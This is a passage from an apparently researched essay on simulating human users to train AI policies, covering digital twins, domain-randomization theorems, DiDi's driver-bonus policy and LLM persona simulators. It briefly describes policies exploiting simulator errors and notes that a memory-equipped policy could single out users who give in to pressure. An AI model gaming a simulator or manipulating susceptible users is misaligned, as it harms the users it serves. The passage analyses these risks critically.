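Park and colleagues also ran five published experiments on both the real and the simulated participants. The same four experiments replicated in both groups, and the effect sizes had a correlation of 0.98. That correlation is somewhat suspect because it rests on five points, and one effect was about ten times larger than any other in the human data. Among the other four, the correlation is about 0.75. The simulated effects were also much too large. In an experiment on how power affects trust, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations in people and 2.97 in their simulations.

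Newer tests of simulated survey respondents are mostly discouraging. Some of these tests use digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as particular people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, finds that digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and that nearly all of them give the same answer to some questions. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which digital twins failed to reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on.

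Training on records of human behaviour helps, as it did for user simulators. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by fine-tuning a language model on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did. It also generalised to experiments with new cover stories, changed structures and entirely new domains. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that critics have attacked the method behind the claim that Centaur can simulate any experiment describable in words, and dispute what exactly it predicts. One possible worry is that, because people tend to repeat themselves, a model that has seen someone's earlier choices can do well by predicting the same choices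 again.

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach on 210 experiments with 400,491 participants. On studies the model had never seen, its predicted answers were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than before finetuning. So the gap narrows with new data from real people, as we would expect if simulating people is only a harder case of the same problem.

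### Good for one use and bad for another

Language models can forecast trials well and survey answers badly partly because the two tasks are almost independent. Suppose that 60% of people support a policy and that an advertisement raises this to 65%. A simulator that gives 62% before the advertisement and 63% after it is never off by more than two points, but it misses most of the effect. A simulator that gives 40% and 45% underestimates support by 20 points both times, yet it gets the advertisement's effect exactly right. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the general point in its title.

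This supports the middle view that a simulator is good or bad only for a given use. Suh and colleagues take this view when they propose judging a user simulator by how well the assistants trained on it serve real people, instead of by how human its messages look. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* similarly describes simulated participants as unreliable replacements for people in experiments and explores other ways to use a model's predictions. Roboticists have long judged simulators this way. The simulator used to train the robot hand to turn a block was little use for a sphere, but nobody concluded that it was a bad simulator in general.

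Suppose a clinic wants to know which of two reminders brings in more patients. The reminders actually raise attendance by 1 and 2 percentage points, but a simulator predicts 4 and 8. The clinic will still choose the better reminder. But if that reminder is worth its cost only when it raises attendance by at least 3 points, the clinic will waste money by relying on the prediction.

Training a policy is more demanding than either decision because it exploits the simulator's errors. If a simulator is accurate about 999 replies in 1,000 and greatly overrates the last one, a test of its average accuracy will barely detect the error, but a learning algorithm will probably find it. None of the forecasting studies searched for the treatment that the model was most wrong about.

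### What still divides the two views

Someone on either side could accept all of these results. The two sides still disagree partly about coverage, meaning whether real people fall within the range of people that a designer can simulate. Pew's finding that simulated respondents exaggerate group differences is a bad sign for coverage, although a designer might widen the range on purpose. The two sides also disagree about whether anything in a person stays fixed long enough to estimate, as a pendulum's mass does.

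Users also react to the policy itself. The enlarged state describes this reaction correctly, but researchers still have to find out how strongly and how soon real users react. They also don't know whether a policy optimized against simulated users keeps its advantage with real ones, since accurate forecasts for ordinary treatments are little evidence of accuracy on the unusual replies that optimization finds.

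The last question doesn't arise in the robot experiments, where success depends only on whether the hand turns the block or drops it. If a recommender system changes what its users want, however, someone has to decide whether to score the result by their old preferences or their new ones.

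## Randomizing simulated users: does the real person fall within the range?

Coverage is the easiest of these disagreements to state exactly, because there are theorems about domain randomization that assume it. The method is attractive for simulating people because it doesn't require measuring them. A designer who can't find out how a particular user reacts to pressure could simulate users who react in every plausible way and train one policy to cope with them all, hoping that the real user resembles one of them.

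### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and colleagues describe the simulator as a set of M candidate systems that have the same states, actions and rewards and differ only in their transition probabilities. At the start of each training episode, a program draws one candidate at random and keeps it for all H steps. The policy's input doesn't include which candidate was drawn, but it does include everything that has happened in the episode so far. The theory assumes that training finds the policy with the highest average reward over the M candidates. The real system is one of the M, but nobody knows which.

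A step earns at most 1, so the reality gap cannot exceed H. A guarantee is useful if the gap grows more slowly than H, because the loss per step then shrinks as the episode gets longer. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the gap is at most

D · √(M³ H log(MH))

where D, the diameter, limits how hard it is to undo a mistake. From any state, some policy can reach any other state within D steps on average. D is small for a robot arm, which can simply move back. Because H is under the square root, an episode four times as long has only about twice the loss. No method can do much better in the worst case, since for any policy there is a set of candidates on which the gap is at least of order √(DMH).

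The gap can be far smaller when the candidates are clearly distinguishable. This means that for every pair of them there is some state and action after which their next-state probabilities differ by at least δ. The bound is then

D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴

where S is the number of states. H now appears only inside logarithms, because a policy can work out which system it faces in a limited number of steps and act correctly from then on. But if δ is half as large, the bound is at least sixteen times as large.

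The core of the proof assumes that some policy loses at most C on each of the M candidates, perhaps by first trying actions that distinguish them and then doing what works for the one that remains. Randomized training finds the policy with the lowest average loss, so that average is also at most C. The M losses of the trained policy therefore add up to at most MC. Since none of them is negative, each is at most MC, including the loss on the real system.

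By the same argument, the trained policy's entire loss may fall on one candidate. Chen and colleagues construct such a case, which translates easily to users. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and there are 405 equally common simulated users. A polite reply is worth 0.5 to each of them. A blunt reply is worth less than 0.25 to 404 of them and 1 to the last. Trying bluntness once loses more than 0.25 with each of the 404, or more than 101 in total, and gains at most 50 with the last user. The policy with the best average score therefore never tries it. If the real user is the one who wants bluntness, the policy scores 50 out of a possible 100, even though that exact user was in the training set.

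Traits such as patience vary continuously, so no simulated user will match a real one exactly. For infinite sets, Chen and colleagues therefore also assume that the policy earns similar rewards on all systems close to the real one. The main term of the bound becomes

D · √(d H log(H·N)) / ν

where d and N measure how complex the simulated range is, and ν is the probability of drawing a simulator near the real system. If one draw in a hundred is near, the bound is a hundred times looser than if every draw were. This gets worse quickly as traits are added. If "near" means falling in the closest tenth of the range on every trait, and the traits are independent, ν is 1% for two traits and one in a million for six.

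Taken literally, these bounds guarantee almost nothing for a conversation. If there are ten candidates, D is 2 and the constant factor is 1, the first bound falls below H only once an episode lasts about 53,000 steps. A robot that acts ten times a second takes that many steps in an hour and a half, but conversations with an assistant almost never run to that many messages.

However, these are worst cases, and randomization often does much better. OpenAI randomized so many properties of its robot hand that ν must have been tiny, yet the hand still turned the block, presumably because most of those properties made little difference to what the fingers should do. If ν is small for people, the theorem gives no reason to expect randomization to succeed, but that isn't evidence that it will fail.

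### A user who looks like someone else

Suppose a fundraising chatbot makes one appeal per step for 100 steps and scores 1 for each appeal the user accepts. The designer has simulated two types of user, type A, who accepts only urgent appeals, and type B, who accepts only calm ones. If the policy opens with an urgent appeal, the user's response reveals the type. The policy scores 100 with type A. With type B, it loses the first step, switches to calm appeals and scores 99. Randomization with memory works about as well as possible here.

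Now suppose the real user would accept every calm appeal but only three urgent ones before leaving for good. The policy opens with an urgent appeal, and the user accepts. No simulated user of type B accepts one, so the policy treats the user as type A and continues with urgent appeals. The user leaves after the third, and the policy ends with 3 successes out of a possible 100.

This case violates two of the assumptions. The more obvious violation is that the real user was not in the set. Adding this user as a third type, as common as the other two, would fix the problem. The best policy would then open with a calm appeal, because two of the three types accept it, and would lose only one step with type A. So the designer needed to think of this type of user, but did not need to know anything about this particular one.

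The other violated assumption is that mistakes can be undone. No policy can bring back a user who has left for good, so D is infinite. Chen and colleagues show that the gap can then be of order H even when the real system is in the set. Their example amounts to a choice among M doors, where one door leads to a reward at every later step, the others lead to nothing, and the policy can't go back after choosing. Each candidate has its reward behind a different door. The policy can only guess, so with ten doors and 100 steps it misses nearly 90 rewards on average. The same problem arises with a user who may quit, or whom a system may change irreversibly, unless the policy can first learn enough from harmless actions.

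Memory can also be misused, because a policy that can learn which appeals work on a user can also single out the users who give in to pressure.

### Randomized drivers

In *Sim2Rec*, a different team (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) applied this robotics method to drivers for DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. Every day the company offers each driver a task and a bonus for completing it. The policy chooses the offers, and its reward is the number of orders the driver completes minus the cost of the bonuses.

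It wasn't obvious what to randomize, because DiDi's simulated drivers were neural networks fitted to logs, and a network's weights, unlike friction, have no plain meaning. Most settings of the weights don't imitate any driver, so drawing them at random would have been useless. The team instead trained 15 simulators on the company's own records, varying the random seed and the cities that supplied the data.

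The policy also had to infer what kind of driver it was dealing with. Even a keen driver completes few orders in a city with few passengers, so a policy given only that driver's record may take a long time to distinguish a quiet city from a reluctant driver. Chen, He and colleagues therefore used one network to condense the day's data on all the drivers in a city into a short list of numbers. A second network, with a memory, combined this list with the individual driver's history, so that the policy could adapt online to both the group and the individual.

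The team first tested the networks on an artificial task in which the real system differed from the simulated ones in one number. The real value was 14, and the training values were whole numbers from 6 to 21, excluding those between 10 and 18. The policy still came close to the best possible score, so a real system that lies between simulated ones on a single scale does not need a close match among them. This is encouraging for a trait like patience, but less so for a user who combines traits in a way that no simulated user does.

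The team expected the DiDi simulators to be wrong in places, so they lowered the reward wherever the 15 simulators disagreed. They ran each simulation for at most five days, starting from a recorded situation, so that errors had little time to build up. The policy could not offer a driver anything outside the range of offers that driver had received in the previous 14 days. The team also discarded drivers whose simulated response to money made no sense.

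When the team raised bonuses in the simulators, some simulated drivers completed fewer orders, and 15% of drivers showed this implausible pattern in every simulator. A policy trained without the last two precautions could exploit this by paying drivers less to make them work more. In a simulator kept out of training, that policy raised orders by 8.1% and cut costs by 10%. The policy trained with all the precautions raised orders by only 2% and raised costs by 0.9%, so anyone relying on the held-out simulator would have chosen the wrong policy.

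The penalty for disagreement could not catch this error because the simulators agreed. One plausible cause is that the company had offered larger bonuses to drivers who were driving less, so every network learned to associate bonuses with low activity. Varying the seeds and the cities produced 15 simulators with the same error, and the real drivers were outside their range. The team noticed only because they already knew which way drivers respond to a bonus. Chatbot designers have few rules that reliable, and nobody can say in advance, for example, whether more praise should make a user write more or less.

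The precautions seem to have been enough for DiDi. In a seven-day test on real drivers, the adaptive policy raised the average daily reward by 6.9%. A policy trained on the same simulators with plain domain randomization, without the networks that identify the city and the driver, raised it by 0.1%. Randomization therefore had almost no effect on the reward unless the policy could also tell drivers apart.

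This is good evidence that the method can work on people in favourable conditions. DiDi had plenty of logs, each action was just a few numbers, and the policy stayed within the offers that drivers had already seen. The test was also too short to show whether drivers would behave differently once they noticed the new pattern of offers.

### Fitting the range to data

DiDi's team chose their simulators partly by training them on records, and records can also be used to choose the range itself. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) analyse a method that replaces a uniform range with a bell-shaped distribution over the simulator's parameters. The method picks the centre and spread that make the recorded transitions most probable, and training then draws simulators from this distribution.

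They prove that, as the records accumulate, the centre approaches the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero, so eventually more than half of the draws fall within any chosen distance of the truth. In the bound for infinite sets, ν might then rise from 0.01 to more than 0.5, which would tighten the main term at least fiftyfold. They also tighten the bound for clearly distinguishable candidates by removing the squared logarithm.

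The proof requires that the records come from one fixed system, that this system belongs to the simulated family, and that the records include situations that reveal its parameters. Records from a robot can meet all three conditions reasonably well, but user logs meet none of them easily.

Logs come from many people, and the method scores each recorded step separately, so it cannot distinguish differences between users from randomness in each user's behavior. In one hypothetical population, half the users accept every urgent appeal and the other half accept none. In another, all users are alike, and each accepts an urgent appeal with probability one half. Users accept half of the urgent appeals in both populations, so single steps look the same. But a policy that adapts to the individual would gain a great deal in the first population and nothing in the second. A designer could solve this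 by fitting whole histories instead of single steps, but that requires several interactions with each user.

The records may also lack the situations that would reveal how users differ. If a chatbot has only made calm appeals, its logs contain no information about who tolerates urgent ones. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fit then approaches a set of parameter values that explain the records equally well. Training on the whole set would be safer than training on whichever member the program happens to find.

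The most worrying case is a real system outside the simulated family. The fitting procedure still picks whatever explains the records best, without testing whether that explanation is good enough. If the family contains only types A and B, the fit will represent the user who tolerates three urgent appeals as some mixture of the two.

### Close simulators and broken limits

The gap measures only lost reward, but a designer may also want to limit harm. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained by domain randomization can break a safety limit even when every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real system.

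Their example also works for a phone app. Suppose the app can greet new users with a lively notification or a quiet one, and some users then form a habit of using it late at night. Each night of use brings the company one unit of reward and does one unit of harm. In every simulator, 51% of users form the habit after a lively notification and 50% after a quiet one. The designer caps average harm at exactly the level that 51% would produce. Training chooses the lively notification because it earns more and stays within the limit. But in reality the figures are 52% and 51%, so only the quiet notification stays within the limit. Every simulator was off by one percentage point, and any smaller error would have the same result.

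The example shows that a safety limit needs a margin, because training pushes the policy right up to the limit, just as a gripper policy learns to squeeze barely hard enough. It does not show that a nearly correct simulator can lead to disaster, since the real harm exceeds the limit by only a percentage point. To add this margin, As and colleagues treat actions as more harmful when their predicted outcomes vary widely across simulators. Their policies stayed within the limits on two real robots.

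To prove that this works, they assume that the real system is close to the average of the simulators. They also use the spread of the simulators' predictions to estimate how wrong those predictions are. That estimate can be misleading when the simulators model people. DiDi's simulators, for example, agreed with each other about drivers who supposedly worked less when they were paid more. It therefore matters whether different simulated users at least make different mistakes.

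### Twenty-four language models playing the user

The obvious way to get different mistakes is to use different language models. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 simulators, of which 22 were general models playing a role and 2 were models trained as user simulators.

The team took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted each user's goal, and had every simulator pursue those goals with the same assistant. A language model then described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, responded to answers, gave background and expressed themselves. The team sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. They report the difference as a divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are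 identical. For comparison, they measured the divergence between two groups of real users with similar goals.

| Users compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| UserLM-8b (trained simulator) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b combined | 0.251 | 0.401 |
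| gemma-4-31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 combined | 0.346 | 0.572 |

Even the best simulators were far from real users. For every simulator, a simple classifier could tell the descriptions of real and simulated users apart at least 90.9% of the time. Larger models were not reliably better. UserLM-8b, a small fine-tuned simulator that Naous and colleagues built, came closest to real users on writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

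Mehri and colleagues looked at the clusters for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding to see what the gap consisted of. The model reproduced users who ask for alternatives, reject a proposed solution or point out errors. It missed users who write tersely, give orders and treat the exchange as a transaction. It also produced behaviour that real users rarely show, such as effusive thanks, frequent greetings and formal goodbyes. An assistant trained on these simulated users would have little practice with people who give short, blunt instructions.

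The simulators also resembled each other. In 30% of simulator pairs, the divergence was below 0.10, less than half the distance from the best simulator to real users. Combining simulators by picking a model at random for each conversation helped only when their behaviour was complementary. Gemini and GPT-5.4 together came closer to real users than either did alone, but on coding they were still about eight times as far away as other real users were. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to gemma-4-31B made the match worse.

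These results come from role-players that knew only the user's goal, and newer models may do better. They are still a poor start for domain randomization across models, because terse users are common and most of the models have similar habits. Training models to behave as assistants might be part of the cause. In a preliminary writing experiment, a small model was closer to real users before this training than after it.

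### Personas as random draws

A designer can vary the simulated user's instructions instead of the model. One simulated user might be a retired teacher who dislikes jargon, and the next a student in a hurry. Each persona then works like a draw of the friction coefficient, and it can stay fixed for a whole conversation, as the theorems require. Because personas are easy to generate, a designer might hope that a million of them will include someone similar to each real user.

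How much simulated users vary depends first on what their descriptions contain. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) studied datasets of people's judgements of texts on questions where opinions differ. Demographic, social and behavioural persona variables explained less than 10% of the variance in these judgements. A large language model given the variables captured 81% of the variance that a statistical model fitted to the real answers could explain with them. The language model therefore used the variables fairly well, but they held little information about the judgements. Even a perfect simulator that varied only these facts would miss most of the differences between people.

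Having the model choose its words more randomly adds variation, but it doesn't give each simulated user stable traits. A real user who hates being rushed will still hate it ten messages later. If the simulator picks that trait at random again with every message, a policy gains no advantage from learning to recognise such users.

The evidence so far is against using longer descriptions of simulated users. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that richer personas made simulated people more alike and did not reproduce the disagreement found within real subgroups. Personas that specified only age and gender predicted behaviour better than detailed customer profiles did.

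Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, measured how much of the range of real people's answers simulated people cover. They wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, had eight language models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona, and compared the results with the answers of 2,058 real people. They drew a neighbourhood around each real person, reaching as far as that person's nearest human neighbours, and counted the neighbourhoods that contained at least one simulated person. Between 6% and 80% did, depending on the model.

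The best model's 80% coverage overstates how well it reproduces human variation. Simulated people who all lie on one winding curve could reach most of the neighbourhoods while varying in fewer independent ways than real people do. Xiao and colleagues therefore estimated the number of independent directions in which answers varied among similar people. They found 14.4 for the real people and 7.3 for the model with 80% coverage. When they raised the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, coverage grew slowly and stayed far below the human level, so even a million personas would probably not close the gap.

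Xiao and colleagues combined attributes at random as a stress test, so their personas did not match the real sample. But one of the models also gave clustered answers when it received profiles of the real participants.

The models that followed their instructions best instead exaggerated the differences between people. Simulated people given personas high on a trait differed from those given personas low on it by 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between ordinary human groups. That comparison is slightly unfair because the human groups weren't selected for the trait, but even the top and bottom thirds of a normally distributed population differ by only about four standard deviations.

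The same models that exaggerate differences between groups also flatten differences within them. The exaggeration would not matter much for domain randomization, which often uses a wider range than reality, but the flattening does. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), models answering as members of a demographic group gave less diverse answers than real members did, for every group and every type of question. Digital twins of particular people also vary too little. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study in which the twins varied less than the people they copied on 154 of 164 outcomes. A designer who asks for old and young users, or for left-wing and right-wing ones, may get groups that are too far apart, with few of the people who don't fit their group. Those users are the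 most important to include in training, because the policy is likely to misjudge them.

Training a model to play characters doesn't reliably help either. Xiao and colleagues compared models before and after this training, and coverage fell from 47% to 16% in one model family and from 64% to 38% in another. The training used fictional characters and similar role-play data, so these results don't show how training on records of real users would affect coverage.

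### Aiming for breadth

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) propose covering the whole range of possible people, then adjusting the proportions if someone needs a realistic population. They argue that most simulations try to match the average user or the most common answers, and that rare users cause many of the failures a test is supposed to find.

Their generator is a program that first assigns each simulated person a position on the traits that matter in a given setting, such as budget and diet for users of a food delivery app, and then has a language model write the descriptions. This prevents the model from filling the population with the characters it produces most often. To improve the program, they had another model repeatedly rewrite its code and kept the versions that produced the most varied answers. On new questionnaires, the best generator covered 82%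 of the space of possible answers, compared with 73% for a persona collection based on US demographic statistics. It also captured the distribution of traits among real people better than methods designed for that purpose.

So designers can broaden the range of simulated users to some extent, rather than accept whatever variety a language model produces by default. But even the best generator left 18% of the space of possible answers uncovered. Breadth also has a drawback, as it did for Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum, because every implausible user in the training set lowers the probability of drawing one who resembles the real user. A policy that adapts quickly can avoid much of this problem, as the DiDi policy did, but only if users reveal their type early and the policy's first mistakes do not drive them away.

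These studies also don't measure the coverage that the theorems require. Paglieri and colleagues compare answers to questionnaires, as do Xiao and colleagues, while Mehri and colleagues compare behaviour towards one fixed assistant. In the theorems, coverage applies to the transition probabilities, which include how a user would respond to actions that no assistant has tried on them. The user who accepted three urgent appeals gave the same first answers as type A. A population of simulated users could match real people on every questionnaire and still not include anyone who leaves after the third appeal. To find out whether such users exist, somebody has to make the third appeal to real people and record what they do.

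## Estimating a person's parameters: is there something fixed to measure?

Trying something on real people and recording what they do is a form of system identification. To do this for a robot, engineers choose inputs that will reveal its unknown parameters, record how it responds, find the parameter values that best reproduce the recordings, and check the fitted simulator on inputs they did not use for fitting. If researchers could do the same for a person, they would no longer need to guess at a range of simulated users and hope that it includes the real one.

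### Finding the mass of a pendulum

Rizvi and Tomar's simulated pendulum shows why the choice of inputs matters. Longer pendulums swing more slowly, but mass doesn't affect the rate, so someone watching a pendulum swing freely can work out its length but not its mass. To find the mass, someone has to push the pendulum and see how much it speeds up. Rizvi and Tomar applied random torques up to the motor's limit in both directions. They then tried 3,721 combinations of mass and length and kept the one that best predicted the pendulum's speed one step ahead.

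The estimates were not very accurate. Fifty recordings reduced the combined error in mass and length only from 1.12, for the initial guess, to 0.64. Yet the policy trained on these estimates did as well as any in the study, presumably because balancing a pendulum depends more on some combination of mass and length than on either alone. This suggests that a simulator of people can also be useful without getting their psychology exactly right.

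The procedure requires that the parameters stay fixed until the policy has used them, that the inputs vary enough to tell the parameters apart, and that the measurement leave the system roughly unchanged. Robots don't always meet these requirements, because their parts wear out. With people, all three are in doubt, though only the second, telling the parameters apart, has an impossibility theorem against it.

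### A click with two explanations

Suppose a news app has always put sensational headlines on crime stories and plain ones on science stories. One reader opens 60% of the crime stories and 20% of the science stories. She may be more interested in crime, or she may be equally interested in both subjects but more likely to click on sensational headlines, by 40 percentage points. Both explanations fit the log exactly, and ten more years of the same data would not distinguish them.

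Now the app puts sensational headlines on every story. If the reader's clicks came from interest, she will still open 20% of the science stories, but if they came from a weakness for sensational headlines, she will open 60%. With equal numbers of each kind of story, her overall click rate stays at 40% in the first case and rises to 60% in the second.

So far this problem is the same as the pendulum's, and so is the solution. The app can give a few randomly chosen stories the other kind of headline and see what she does. Suppose this test shows that the headline fully explains her clicks. A simulator can now predict them, but we still don't know what she wants. She may enjoy sensational stories, or the headlines may mislead her into opening stories she then regrets. Both explanations predict the same clicks for every choice of headlines, so no further experiment of this kind can show which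 is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which contains all the person's biases and mistakes and turns those values into behaviour, a policy π = p(R). For any π and any R, they showed that some p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because p can be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Even complete knowledge of what someone would do in every situation therefore rules out no reward function.

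Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out planners that seem contrived, like that one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program that produces any sensible explanation can also compute the person's behaviour, and a few extra lines can then turn that behaviour into an absurd explanation. For example, the person might want nothing and act as they do regardless, value exactly what they do at each moment and never make a mistake, or hate everything they do and always choose the worst option. The shortest program for each of these is at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest explanation of all.

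Reversing the sign of both parts also produces the same behavior. A person who wants R and pursues it fairly well can behave exactly like a person who wants −R and pursues it very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate opposite goals with a poker game in which Alice holds a full house, Bob is playing with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand.

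### How much the theorem rules out

Critics have replied that the argument about simplicity is incomplete. It shows that the absurd explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one, but the sensible explanation might be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal reasons to doubt this, chiefly that specifying human biases takes a lot of information and that nobody has found a simple way to do it. The critics add that scientists still find simplicity useful in physics, even though someone could similarly replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens.

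That is a fair criticism of the argument about complexity, but it is less convincing against the argument about reversed signs. A sensible explanation and its reverse differ in length by a few symbols at most, so length is a weak reason to choose between them. The choice matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the reader of the news app, because it determines whether to give her more or less of what she clicks on.

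The theorem is less damaging for simulators than it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's complete behaviour, so there is nothing left to predict. A simulator that only has to reproduce clicks doesn't need a model of what the reader wants if it has data on her clicks in all the relevant situations. The theorem is a problem for anyone who wants to judge whether a policy made her better off, and for a simulator that has to predict her behaviour in situations missing from the data using a theory of what she wants.

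Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this second problem arises even if people are rational apart from some random variation. Let r(s, a) be a reward function that explains someone's behaviour. Then so does

r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) P(s′|s, a) − h(s)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, β is the weight the person gives to the next period relative to this one, and h is any function of the state. In effect, the person receives a payment h on entering each state and gives it back on leaving, so the payments cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. If the transition probabilities change, the payments no longer cancel. Two reward functions that explained the old behaviour equally well then predict different behaviour in the new environment.

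Rawat and Rust report that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to a constant, if the researcher assumes the person is rational. Without any assumption about how people err, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies no matter how many environments the researcher tries.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and that observation cannot supply these assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, examine two assumptions that would be enough to avoid the obvious failures. One is that people come fairly close to getting what they want. The other is that researchers know what people want in some tasks, so they can measure people's errors there and allow for them in other tasks.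 Both also require people to make the same kinds of errors in similar tasks.

In some settings, researchers can realistically know what someone wants. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. This assumption let economists infer the players' beliefs about their chances from the direction of their serves. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using behaviour from tasks with known rewards to train a model that infers rewards directly from behaviour. But someone who makes sensible choices when serving may still make poor ones when browsing the news, and Shah and colleagues themselves expect people to have different biases in different tasks.

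The experiments used simulated agents moving around a grid. Some were short-sighted, and others were overconfident or gave in to nearby temptations. The results were mixed. Learning the bias from data could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network that represented the agents' planning was inaccurate, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

Assuming that people more or less know what they are doing can work well. Rawat and Rust cite a project that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Drivers have a clear goal and plenty of practice. The assumption is less reliable for the news app, because a system that optimizes headlines for clicks will select exactly those that make the reader act against her own interests.

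### Asking the same person twice

Identification also requires the parameters to stay constant. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by having people choose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people made 60 such choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six pairs of patients, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognize.

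People made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, where almost everyone agreed, and between 85.8% and 87.9% of the time on three hard pairs. Someone who chose at random would score about 60%, because the measure counts whichever patient the person chose more often. Answers varied more on pairs that people found difficult. Accidental choices don't seem to explain the changes, since participants had to confirm each choice and corrected it in fewer than 2% of trials.

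A person's answers can vary even when the parameter behind them is fixed. Suppose someone picks patient A 86% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers will agree with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%. But the 86% may never change, and researchers can estimate it by repeating the question enough times. A simulator that always picks patient A will match 86% of the answers. The agreement between a person's own answers is therefore not an upper limit on a simulator's accuracy, although researchers often use it as a benchmark.

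Some evidence suggests that the parameters themselves change. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session and found that the models' predictions for the same person differed significantly. They suggest that people may have changed how they made the decision. If the weight someone gives to, say, a patient's age can change within two weeks, a simulator fitted to one session will be somewhat out of date by the next.

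Surveys show similar consistency. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of their interview study, reports that people gave the same answer to 79.5% of 150 survey questions after two weeks. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building digital twins, gives a figure of 81.72% across 17 tasks, with partial credit for numerical answers close to the earlier ones. Broad traits are steadier. In Park and colleagues' study, the correlation between people's two sets of personality scores was 0.95. But knowing that someone is an extravert is far from enough to predict what they will type.

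Many of the things surveys measure are stable enough over two weeks to estimate, if researchers repeat the measurement. None of these studies shows how the same people would answer after a year of using a chatbot every day.

### Preferences that form during the question

Random variation would be fairly easy to handle, but it is harder to estimate a preference that did not exist until somebody asked about it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by the psychologist Dan Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The digits served as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. If a person had a fixed price in mind for a box of chocolates, an irrelevant number should not have changed it.

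Other studies they cite suggest the same is true of more important matters. The order of two questions can change how people describe their own values. In research on gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for the other answer. Many psychologists conclude that people construct some of their preferences as they answer, from whatever comes to mind.

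A researcher can treat the anchor as part of the input and estimate how strongly people react to it, so that the fixed parameter is this reaction rather than the price. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and they question whether anyone can measure it for a single person rather than a sample. A simulator would need a separate estimate for each kind of product, and perhaps for each person.

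This matters more for a chatbot than for a survey, because an interviewer can read the same neutral question to everybody. A shopping assistant that mentions a price before asking about the customer's budget has helped create the budget it records, and nobody can tell from its logs what the customer would have said without hearing the price.

### Questions that change behaviour

Asking can also affect what people do later, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. In its simplest form, asking people whether they intend to do something makes them more likely to do it. In 1993, the marketing researcher Vicki Morwitz and colleagues reported that members of a large consumer panel were more likely to buy a car or a computer if a survey had asked about their plans to buy one.

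Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, agree that the effect is small on average. Wood and colleagues put it at 0.24 standard deviations in 2016, and Wilding and colleagues at 0.14 in the same year. Rodrigues and colleagues, who looked only at randomized trials on health behaviour, put it at 0.09 in 2015. If half of a group would do something anyway, these figures mean that the question raises the share to about 60%, 56% or 54%, respectively. The lower figures are probably closer to the truth, because better-controlled studies found smaller effects and positive results seem to have been more likely to be published.

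Even a shift of four percentage points can matter, because the gains from training on simulated users can be smaller than that, as they were at Taobao. If a researcher asks users how much they trust an assistant and then measures how often they come back, asking the question could easily change their return rate by more than the effect being studied.

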